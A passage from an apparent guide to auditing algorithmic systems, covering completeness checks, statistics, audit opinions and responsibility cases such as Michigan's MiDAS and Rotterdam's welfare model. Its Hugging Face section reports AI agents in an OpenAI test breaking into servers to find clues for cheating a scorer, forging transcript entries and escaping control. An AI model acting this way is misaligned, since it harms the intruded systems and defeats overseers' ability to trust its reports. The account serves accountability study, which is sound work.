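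The error did less damage to another study, whose main conclusion held. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis on corrected figures. They had argued that the dataset exaggerated fake news because it included only widely shared links. Fake news made up 7% of clicks in the corrected data rather than 10%, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it should have. The corrected share was still about three times the 2.5% found in a representative sample from the ratings company Nielsen, down from about four times.

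Their original paper contained a sign of the problem. When they limited the Nielsen sample to the links in Facebook's dataset, they got 7%, while Facebook's data gave 10%. The missing users turned out to explain the gap, but at the time it could also have come from another difference between the datasets, such as how each covered phones and computers.

Facebook seems to have made an honest mistake with the researchers' data, but it has also chosen what to disclose. According to The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021), Facebook reportedly held back the first edition of its public content report because it made the company look bad, and released it only after details emerged. An auditor can't know in advance whether an omission will be accidental or deliberate, so her checks have to catch both.

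### Sampling from the right list

Suppose the city gives the auditor its fraud program's logs for 40,000 claims, and she picks 500 at random. If the city left out the month after a software update, no claim from that month can appear in her sample. She should start from a different list, such as the register of welfare applications, pick 500 claimants from it and ask for each one's log. She will then notice if any of those logs are missing.

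The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did something similar at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked on their first two visits from about 285 transcripts of individual AI agents' actions. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had played other parts. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board.

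To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were incomplete, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset, so the check depended on OpenAI's continued cooperation.

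More complete evidence also takes longer to read. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. An auditor who delegates the reading should compare the number of records her software analysed with the number she received.

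### Comparing separate records

Giglietto found the missing users because Facebook had published overlapping figures. An auditor can plan such comparisons, preferably between records that people kept for different reasons. If the developer charges the city for each claim its program scores, the invoices provide a count that nobody prepared for the audit. If the invoices covered 52,000 claims and the logs only 40,000, the city would have to explain the other 12,000. For audits of frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend systematically comparing public and private documents.

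Outsiders can sometimes build a separate record. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used a panel of 1,315 people whose news feeds it could examine, a tiny number compared with Facebook's 220 million US users. Facebook's report gave the number of people who had seen each site, while The Markup counted how often each site appeared. By its count, many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news. One panelist's feed showed articles from the conservative outlet Newsmax 1,065 times in three months, but a count of viewers would include that person only once.

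When two sources give different counts, both could be correct, because they may have measured different things. The auditor has to investigate the mismatch to find out whether records are missing.

### Re-running tests and matching versions

An auditor can re-run some of the company's internal tests to check whether it carried them out as described. She should choose them from a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned or didn't report. If the company published only its luckiest results, her scores will tend to be worse.

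The auditor needs enough trials to distinguish a real discrepancy from chance. Suppose the company reports that its model refused 96% of a set of dangerous requests, and she gets 90%. With 50 requests in each test, the difference is 48 refusals against 45, which chance could easily explain. With 500 in each, it is 480 against 450, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

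The explanation may still be innocent. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it. The network, made up of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code and settings, keep full logs, and investigate substantial differences from the developer's published scores.

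To check that her copy of the fraud program is the version in use, the auditor can run 500 claims from last month's logs through it and compare the scores with those the city recorded. A simple scoring program should give the same score to the same claim every time. If the scores differ, the city used another version, other settings or other data.

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so an auditor has to look for patterns across many answers. *Rank tests* are one way to do this, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops one for models whose weights are public. For each request, the auditor might collect one answer from the public service and 99 from a copy she knows is genuine, then sort all 100 by how typical they are of the genuine model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere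 in the order. If its answers keep landing near one end, the service is probably running something else. The test can detect a compressed version of the same model, and on five live services it gave results close to those of other methods.

Tests that rely on a single reference copy can mistake an honest company's engineering choices for a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this weakness by testing whether any legitimate way of running the model could have produced the answers. The auditor needs only the text of those answers, but she must be able to run the model herself. For a closed frontier model, the company would have to provide a reference copy in a controlled environment or use a secure enclave to prove which version is running. The auditor should also repeat the check on several dates after the audit.

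### Accounting for computing power

To find models that a company hasn't mentioned, an auditor can use *compute accounting*, which means tracking the company's computing power to check that it was used as the company claims. Brundage and his co-authors consider this technically hard, and expect that auditors working at the lower assurance levels will have to take the company's figures on trust.

The arithmetic is simple if the records are good. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its records assign 120 million to training, 70 million to serving customers and 15 million to research. That leaves 11 million unexplained, or about 5%. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is less than a sixth of the Illinois law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the company couldn't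 have trained a whole model that reaches the threshold in those hours. It could have done a lot of fine-tuning, or the chips may have been idle or under repair.

The auditor should check the number of chips against purchase records and electricity bills. She should also inspect some of the labelled jobs, since 120 million hours recorded as "training" might include work on a model that nobody mentioned to her.

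### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know about records that nobody gave the auditor. She can ask an engineer which tests he ran last year and then look for the results in the company's folder. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets. Such questions are worth asking early, because how the company selected the records often suggests what will be missing.

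Some employees will speak only if the company can't punish them for it. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for people who report theft or computing power the company hasn't accounted for. A reward may also attract false reports, so the auditor should treat a tip as a reason to look for records rather than a finding.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list outside auditors as recipients of these reports, so an auditor's contract should require the company to protect people who report dangers to the auditor as well.

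People who rate AI companies now pay considerable attention to whistleblowing policies. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions about them and six about outside safety testing before release. But staff may not trust even an excellent written policy, so the auditor can ask interviewees whether they know about the reporting channel and would use it.

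### What a clean result leaves open

Even with complete records and the right model, 3,000 clean trials leave room for a failure rate of about one in 1,000, as in the earlier chatbot example. That limit comes from a short calculation. Suppose each use of a system has a probability *p* of failing. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, she looks for the *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

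(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

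A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

The rule requires independent trials. If the auditor sends the same 30 requests 100 times each, she has 3,000 answers but may have learned about only 30 situations. In the worst case her bound is close to 10% rather than 0.1%. She also needs to recognise failures. If her grading software catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

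Most importantly, the trials must resemble real use. Suppose the auditor finds no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen welfare claims, but half of the city's claims could never have entered her sample, as happened with Facebook's users. She has good evidence about the half she could sample but none about the rest, so the failure rate across all claims could be anything up to about 50%. A larger sample from the same half would hardly change that.

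The rule applies to completeness checks too. If she traces 100 randomly chosen claimants to their logs and finds every log, up to 3% of the logs could still be missing, and the missing logs might be the ones the city least wants her to read.

### When the auditee withholds evidence

Financial auditors have established rules for what to do when a client withholds records. The international standard is ISA 705, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, has issued its own version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). It distinguishes between accounts that are wrong and accounts that the auditor couldn't check. Auditors also judge whether the actual or possible errors are *pervasive*, which broadly means that they affect the accounts as a whole rather than one part.

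| | Significant but confined | Significant and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor approves the accounts except for a named problem. In an *adverse opinion*, she says that the accounts as a whole do not give a fair picture. In a *disclaimer of opinion*, she declines to give an opinion and explains why.

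If managers restrict an audit after it has begun, and the restriction is likely to affect the auditor's opinion, she must ask them to lift it. If they refuse, she normally tells the board and looks for other evidence. If that evidence is sufficient, she can give her opinion as usual. If it isn't, she qualifies her opinion, unless the possible errors are pervasive. In that case she withdraws from the audit where the law allows it, or disclaims an opinion if she can't withdraw. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't approve individual items in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

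These categories would suit an AI audit quite well. If the city withheld one month of logs, the auditor might approve the rest of the record and name the missing month. If it withheld all its logs and she had no other way to measure how the program treats immigrants, she should decline to give a conclusion. An adverse conclusion would require evidence that the program treats immigrants unfairly.

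The *adverse inferences* that Brundage and his co-authors recommend go further. An auditor who draws one concludes, as courts sometimes do, that the withheld material would probably have hurt the party that withheld it. The paper cites ISA 705 as established practice for this, but the standard does not go that far. A refusal can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but the auditor needs evidence of actual errors before she can give an adverse opinion. The standard adds only that a restriction imposed by managers may affect her assessment of the risk of fraud and her decision about whether to continue.

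An auditee can reasonably object that a refusal may have nothing to do with guilt. Privacy law may forbid the city to release medical files, or the developer may have promised another customer to keep its data secret. If an auditor could treat any refusal as a bad result, she could produce a bad result just by asking for something the company can't give her.

If auditors treat every refusal to provide evidence as neutral, the companies with the worst records have the most to gain by refusing. A listed company has a reason not to hide its books, because a disclaimer of opinion alarms its lenders and shareholders. An AI company may lose very little from an inconclusive audit, particularly if nobody hears about it. When METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four frontier companies in early 2026, it let participants withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their private information.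 Readers can't know whether another company started and then left. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

An auditor can infer less from a refusal to release logs when organizations with good logs also refuse. Imagine 100 cities, 20 of which have logs that show unfair treatment. If 12 of those 20 refuse to release their logs, and so do 12 of the 80 cities with good logs, then half of the cities that refuse have logs that show unfair treatment. A refusal would raise the auditor's suspicion from 20% to 50%, which is significant but far from proof. If privacy law made all 100 cities refuse, she would learn nothing from a refusal. Nobody has measured these refusal rates for AI companies, so she shouldn't put a number on her suspicion in a report.

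A limited kind of adverse inference is defensible despite the objection. The auditor should draw one only if the material bears on a criterion set beforehand, the auditee has it and could lawfully show it to her, and she has offered a less revealing alternative. The inference should affect only the claim that the material would have tested, and the auditee should be able to reverse the inference by producing the material. If the city refuses without a good reason, she can report that she does not credit its claim of equal treatment. She still can't report that the program discriminates, but the council can ask the city why it should keep using a program that it won't let anyone check.

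## Tracing an error to a responsible party

Suppose the city hands over every log, and the auditor proves the city's fraud program treats immigrants unfairly. The developer blames the cut-off score the city chose, the city replies that it followed the developer's manual, and the caseworkers say they only investigated the claims on their list. All three statements may be true. The council then has proof of harm, but nobody accepts responsibility for it.

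### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it common for no one to answer for a harm. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so, and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) updated her account for machine learning.

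1. *Many hands.* This is the problem, which Bovens also described, of finding who is responsible among many contributors. In machine learning, one team may choose the data, another may turn a business goal into something a model can predict, and others train the model and monitor it. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained, with many hands of its own.
2. *Bugs.* Developers can present errors as a natural hazard of software, so that nobody seems to be at fault. That excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong.
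3. *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine because it is the most immediate cause of the harm. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
4. *Ownership without liability.* Companies own and profit from their software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the licence terms. Everyone may know whose software failed, and the contract may still protect the owner.

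An auditor can partly counter the excuse that errors are inevitable. Cooper et al. imagine a model for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. The developer can reasonably say that a single missed cancer was one of the expected errors. But if a clinic checks 1,000 cases and finds 100 errors where it expected about 60, chance is not a believable explanation. Someone then has to find out whether the developer was careless or the clinic's patients differed from the people in the training data. The auditor can make this argument only if the developer stated the expected error rate beforehand.

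Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's account with Bovens's definition of accountability. They point out that a forum may hold people accountable for harm they did not directly cause, because they can pay compensation, can explain the harm or were in charge. They also regard tracing harm through many hands as a technical problem that people can work on.

### Three steps to an impact ratio of 0.60

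An employer uses a scoring tool on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It selects 330 from group A and 198 from group B, which gives an impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) of 0.60. The tool's developer had recommended a cut-off score, but the employer's managers set a stricter one, and its recruiters could overrule the tool to select or reject an applicant.

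| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Record that separates this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's recommended cut-off | 600 (60%) | 510 (51%) | 0.85 | Every applicant's original score, the model version and the written recommendation |
| Employer's stricter cut-off | 300 (30%) | 195 (19.5%) | 0.65 | A dated log of settings, with the name of whoever changed them |
| After recruiters' overrides | 330 (33%) | 198 (19.8%) | 0.60 | A log of each override, with the recruiter's name and reason |

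Nobody used the recommended cut-off on these applicants, so the auditor calculates the first row by applying it to their stored scores. The employer must therefore have kept the scores of the people it rejected. If the employer instead rescores the old applications with the current version of the tool, the auditor may be examining a different model from the one used at the time.

An auditor who sees only the outcomes can report that the ratio is 0.60, that this is below the four-fifths threshold, and that the employer made the final decisions, but she can't say where the disparity arose. The tool might have passed 30% of both groups, in which case the recruiters created the whole gap. Or it might have passed 30% of group A and 15% of group B, a ratio of 0.50, which the recruiters then raised to 0.60. If the employer responded by forbidding recruiters to override the tool, the disparity would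 disappear in the first case and grow in the second.

With all the records, an auditor could try to divide up the blame. The ratio falls by 0.40, from a perfect 1.00 to 0.60. Of this, 0.15 was already there at the recommended cut-off, the stricter cut-off added 0.20, and the overrides added 0.05. By this division, the managers seem to be responsible for half of the problem.

But the auditor could just as well measure the gap in percentage points. The gap is 9 points at the recommended cut-off, 10.5 at the stricter one and 13.2 after the overrides. By this measure, the recommended cut-off accounts for 68% of the final gap and the managers' change for only 11%. Both calculations are correct, and each party will quote the one that gives it less of the blame. The auditor should therefore publish the counts for every stage. If she also reports shares of the gap, she should choose the measure before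 seeing the data.

The managers aren't solely responsible for the second step. If the tool had given both groups the same spread of scores, no cut-off would have produced a gap. The stricter cut-off exposed an existing difference among the highest scores, which the developer may or may not have known about.

The overrides changed the ratio least, but they may involve the worst conduct. Suppose the log shows that recruiters removed 10 people from each group and added 40 of the 700 group A applicants below the cut-off (5.7%) and 13 of the 805 from group B (1.6%). The impact ratio for the additions alone is 0.28. There could be an innocent reason, such as most of group B's excluded applicants having scored much further below the cut-off. The auditor should compare applicants with similar scores and read the recruiters' reasons. If the employer kept only the totals, she would see net gains of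 30 and 3 and could not investigate further.

### Why a causal share is not yet fault

The managers may have raised the cut-off because they had room for about 500 interviews, and the stricter cut-off gave them 495 candidates. That would be a legitimate reason. They would be more clearly at fault if the developer had warned them about the gap among high scorers and they had ignored a fairer way to choose 500 people. The developer would be at fault if it knew about the gap and said nothing. The recruiters may have been following an instruction to favour people whom current staff recommended, in which case whoever wrote the instruction would need to explain it.

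To judge fault, a forum needs to know what each party knew, could have done and had a duty to do. Scores and logs of settings rarely contain this information, so the auditor has to look for it in contracts, test reports, emails and interviews. She therefore needs outside-the-box access even after she has measured every step.

Under US law, an employer can defend a practice that harms one group more than others by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Job applicants may also sue the developer of the hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant's discrimination claims proceed against a software supplier, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not find that Workday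 had discriminated.

An auditor can report which step produced which change and, separately, what she learned about each party's knowledge and duties. She should leave it to a court or another forum to decide who was at fault.

### Houston's secret scores

Houston's school district could not have supplied even the first row of the hiring table. It rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results, and it could dismiss teachers over low EVAAS scores. SAS treated the code as a trade secret and withheld it from the teachers and the district, and the teachers' union sued.

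In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that teachers could go to trial on their claim that having no way to check their scores violated their right to due process. A score might be wrong because of anything from a typing error in the data to a fault in the code. The district also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which might change everyone else's scores. A teacher could therefore find a mistake and still be unable to get it corrected.

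The judge did not find that any particular score was wrong. He thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without making SAS reveal its trade secrets. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

This is a good rule for public bodies because it makes the deployer answer for relying on a decision it can't explain. When many people contributed to a system, the rule can be applied without identifying who made the error. But the teachers never learned whether their scores were right, and SAS never had to explain any mistake there may have been.

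### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan could at least go back and check individual decisions. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the records differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

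The system also spread a worker's pay evenly over the weeks of a quarter. A man who earned all his money in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while he claimed.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff were involved, 44% were wrong. The two groups together included about 44,000 false findings. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had found that 93% were wrong.

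The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't reliably measure how much the staff helped, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The staff may have received cases that were easier to judge or more likely to involve fraud. An error rate of 44% is also terrible in itself, and an auditor who blamed only the automation would miss whatever led people to make nearly 10,000 false findings.

The system falsely accused these people because someone had set it up to treat silence as guilt and someone had chosen to average the pay. To trace the errors to a responsible party, an auditor would need a record of who proposed, approved and warned against each rule.

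The claimants sued the agency in state court, and agency officials and three contractors, Fast Enterprises, SAS and CSG Government Solutions, in federal court. With that many defendants, a contractor can say it built what the agency ordered, and the agency can say it relied on the contractors' expertise. The courts spent years on preliminary questions, including whether the claimants had sued in time. A federal appeals court let a due-process claim against the officials proceed in 2019. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages from the agency for violating the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

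By then, seven years had passed since the agency stopped making the automatic findings. The settlement paid people but did not divide the blame between the agency and its contractors.

### What Rotterdam's model file revealed

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a system similar to the one in the welfare example. From 2017 to 2021, a model scored the city's welfare recipients, and the city investigated those with high scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city later developed it further. Reporters from the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model file through freedom-of-information requests. They also obtained training data on 12,707 past investigations. They published their findings in 2023.

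The reporters had the model file, so they could run the model themselves. They changed one characteristic of a hypothetical person at a time and watched the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised it. These tests separated the model's effect from the caseworkers' later choices, which the reporters could not have done with only the list of people the city investigated.

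The training data helped explain the model's faults. The city's records put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category, so a model trained on them could not learn the difference. The city had not chosen all its earlier investigations at random, so the model partly learned whom investigators had suspected in the past. Some of its 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions of people. Replacing the algorithm would therefore not have fixed an important part of the problem, which lay in the information the city had gathered.

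The reporters could not learn everything from the files. Changing one characteristic at a time can create an unrealistic person, since language, age and family situation tend to go together. The model file also didn't record how investigators treated the people they visited or what Accenture had told the city about the model's limits, so the reporters had to rely on interviews and documents for that. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model after criticism from its own audit office. It still released more than most governments do, and it got worse press than a city that refused would have.

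### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left far better records than any of these cases, but at first it was unclear even which company was involved. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

In August, METR published the findings of investigators who worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that nearly all of the attacking agents, and possibly all, ran on two models. About 95% used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

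About 700 agents took part in the attack, and the investigators could often identify which one was behind a step. For example, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July. Early the next morning, it worked out how to upload a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal other files. That afternoon, agent JAN183411 got its own code running on the servers.

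The reasoning in the transcripts also suggested a motive. OpenAI was testing whether agents could break into software using a specified weakness, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

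That belief also gave the agents a reason to falsify the logs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better forgeries. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it, though the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

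The scope of the inquiry was a bigger obstacle to assigning responsibility than faulty logs were. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the agents' conduct and the test itself. None covered who at OpenAI had approved the tests or what those people knew. The effectiveness of the company's safeguards was also out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

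According to the published chronology, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June. On 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI said that it paused some tests while it dealt with the weakness, and on 7 July it approved restarting them. The agents set up the main message board the following day. To judge that approval, a forum would need to know who gave it, what the security team had found by then and whether anyone objected.

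According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address its causes. That could take weeks or months. The August investigators were open about what they had left out. Even so, a reader can easily conclude from a detailed account of what 38148c and JAN183411 did that the agents were the culprits. This is another case of the scapegoat barrier, which is harder to resist when the agent being blamed has a name and writes messages.

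### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects that view of the attack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

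California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost through OpenAI's practices (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

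None of these allegations is proven. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That last argument has the same weakness as the claim that bugs are inevitable. Even if every lab struggles to control its agents, OpenAI may still have taken less care than it could have.

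California can sue OpenAI without identifying the engineer who made the mistake. It is suing two OpenAI entities and "Does 1–100", a standard placeholder for defendants it might identify later. Florida, which sued in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public, named five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Treating the company as a single actor is the simplest of Bovens's answers to the problem of many hands. But to prove that an attack was foreseeable, California still needs evidence of what people inside the company foresaw.

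OpenAI holds most of that evidence. The California Attorney General says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, three invited investigators received far more material about one incident than California has with its subpoena power about all of them. The investigators, however, had agreed not to ask the questions California is asking.

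### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Most of the missing evidence in these cases would have been cheap to keep and is impossible to recreate. An organisation that wants to be able to trace errors should keep at least the following:

- a copy of every model version and its settings, so that someone can recalculate an old result
- the inputs, score, cut-off and final decision for each person, including those it turned down
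- each override, with a name and a reason
- each change to a rule or setting, with the person who approved it and why
- test results and warnings that the developer and deployer sent each other
- each approval of a risky test, with the evidence that the approver had seen.

The transcripts from OpenAI suggest that the organisation should also store AI agents' logs where the agents can't write to them, and record the time of each action.

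Some laws now require part of this. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many hiring and welfare tools, to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many disputes. Michigan's false findings began in 2013, and the agency was still publishing the results of its reviews in 2017. In many US states, a worker has 300 days to bring a federal discrimination complaint, so an employer that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the evidence before the complaint arrived. California's civil rights rules are more realistic and require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

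Keeping welfare files for a long time puts the people in them at risk. The city could replace claimants' names with codes, restrict access and delete the files once the deadline for legal claims has passed. Deleting them after a month in the name of privacy would mainly protect the city.

Logs show who did something but not always whose job it was. The responsibility matrix in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is meant to fill that gap. It has a row for each of six groups: leaders, designers, developers, the staff who put the system into use, end-users and affected communities. Its columns follow the life of a system, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the results. The authors left the cells blank because the right division of responsibility depends on the system. For the hiring tool, a simplified version organised by decision might look like this:

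| Decision | Developer | Employer's managers | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the tool at different cut-offs | Does it and answers for it | Must read the results | No role |
| Choosing the cut-off | Advises in writing | Decide and answer for it | Must know the reason |
| Overruling a score | No role | Set the rules and check the log | Decide and give a reason |
| Stopping the tool if disparities appear | Must supply data | Decide and answer for it | Report problems |

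With this matrix in place, the managers couldn't say they had never heard about the gap among high scorers, unless the developer had failed to run or send the tests. Either way, it would be easier to identify the employee or company that owed an explanation.

The framework was tried on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing aid. Responsibilities were less clearly divided than the matrix suggests. In the housing project, three of the seven people interviewed had worked as designers, developers and deployers at once, and the system had passed through three different teams. A matrix should therefore list names and dates, and someone has to update it when people leave. Several experts also pointed out that companies which build on another firm's model may need an extra role for whoever connects the two.

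The pilots relied on interviews, and the researchers did not collect the systems' data or performance results. The pilots show that the questions can reveal problems, but not that the matrix would help a council or a court decide who should answer for a particular error. A powerful developer could also write a matrix that assigns every duty to a small customer, much as licence terms do. The forum should treat the matrix as evidence of what the parties agreed, and still hold the developer to any duties the law imposes.

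### Would strict liability make tracing unnecessary?

Under *strict liability*, a party has to pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. If the law made the deployer always compensate people whom its system wrongs, claimants wouldn't need to understand cut-offs and override logs. The deployer could later recover its money from the developer, so it would have a strong reason to keep good records. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for some software, partly because producers are better placed than the public to prevent the harm.

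This is a strong argument when the aim is compensation. Michigan's claimants might have been paid years earlier if they hadn't had to fight over whom they could sue. But a claimant still has to show that the system harmed her. In the hiring example, the employer would have selected 132 more people from group B if it had selected both groups at the same rate. It rejected 802 people from group B, so on average each had about a one in six chance of being among those 132. Without individual scores and reasons, the employer doesn't know whom to compensate. It could pay each of the 802 a sixth of the loss, but that would give too little to those who were harmed and compensate others who weren't.

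Paying also doesn't fix the system. If the employer doesn't know whether the gap came from the tool, the cut-off or the recruiters, it might replace a tool that was working reasonably well and keep the recruiters who caused the gap. And if the harm is large enough, the liable company may go bankrupt before it pays or explains anything.

Paying for a harm is different from answering for it. A rich company could treat compensation as a running cost and never explain why the errors keep happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that an exclusive focus on liability overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility, and cites Nissenbaum among those who stress answerability instead. Florida's lawyers evidently don't expect strict liability to be enough, since PPC Land reports that they also pleaded negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation,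 which depend on what OpenAI did and knew.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability with a way to deal with missing records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the maker doesn't. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so it wouldn't help the applicants from group B. A legislature could apply the same presumption to hiring and welfare systems. An employer that had deleted its override log would then have to prove that its recruiters were not the cause.

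## Reporting the findings and making them count

When the auditor of the welfare program finishes her fieldwork, she may know that the program treats immigrants unfairly and whose decision caused it, but the council and the claimants don't know yet. Seven steps remain, and someone can weaken the result at each one.

| Step | Who should control it | Typical abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual check | The auditor, after hearing the city | The city argues about wording until she softens it |
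| Report | The auditor | She puts the worst finding in an appendix to please the city |
| Redaction | The city proposes cuts, and an outsider settles disputes | The city cuts whatever embarrasses it |
| Publication | The auditor, on a date set in the contract | The city delays the report until it has renewed the program |
| Response | The city writes it, and the council judges it | The city promises improvement without a date |
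| Correction | The city makes it, and the auditor checks it | The developer fixes only the cases she tested |
| Re-audit | The council | The city hires a milder auditor |

### The factual check

The city should see a draft, because a wrong number in the published report would discredit the rest. If the city shows that 300 of the claims the auditor counted were duplicates, she should correct the figure. If it thinks "unfairly" is too harsh a word, it can argue that in its published response.

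Auditors don't always keep the two kinds of comment apart. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in acknowledged changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They also stated that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions. The changes may have improved the report, but readers can't tell whether the draft was blunter. An auditor can deal with this by giving the forum a list of the company's comments and the changes she made in response.

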